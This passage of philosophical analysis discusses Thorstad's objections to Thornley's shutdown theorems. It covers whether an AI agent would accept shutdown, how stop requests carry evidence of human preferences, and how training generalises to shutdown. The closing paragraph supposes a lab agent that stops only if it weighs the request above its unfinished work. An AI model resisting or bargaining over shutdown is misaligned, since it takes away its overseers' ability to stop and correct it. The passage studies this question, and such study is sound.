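Thorstad argues that researchers are trying to solve a harder problem than arguments about human extinction require. If the concern is that nobody could stop an AI from causing an existential catastrophe, the agent needs to accept shutdown only when its actions would lead to such a catastrophe. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, since it might be good for an agent heading toward a catastrophe to encourage a shutdown request.

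A request to stop can change what an agent wants to do. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it for anything. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to obey. Thorstad argues that to show the agent would resist anyway, one has to assume that it is badly mistaken about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, and that this assumption needs its own defence.

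Thorstad also rejects the idea that training leaves an agent's behaviour in new situations unconstrained. A person who has learned not to steal doesn't need a separate lesson about stealing albino snakes, and today's models likewise apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. If a brain-like agent did the same, a hundred shutdown drills might teach it more about permanent shutdown than we would expect from the critic's learning rule alone.

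The dog, however, has learned to care about its owner's commands, and a brain-like agent would care about its programmers' commands only if it had learned to from its reward. Suppose a programmer tells the laboratory agent to stop because one of its cultures might be dangerous. The world model raises the probability of an outbreak, and the agent stops if its critic rates an outbreak as worse than a lost experiment. But people usually switch off a machine for reasons that don't involve a possible disaster, such as a lack of funding or a better version being ready. In those cases, the agent stops only if it gives the request itself more weight than its unfinished work.
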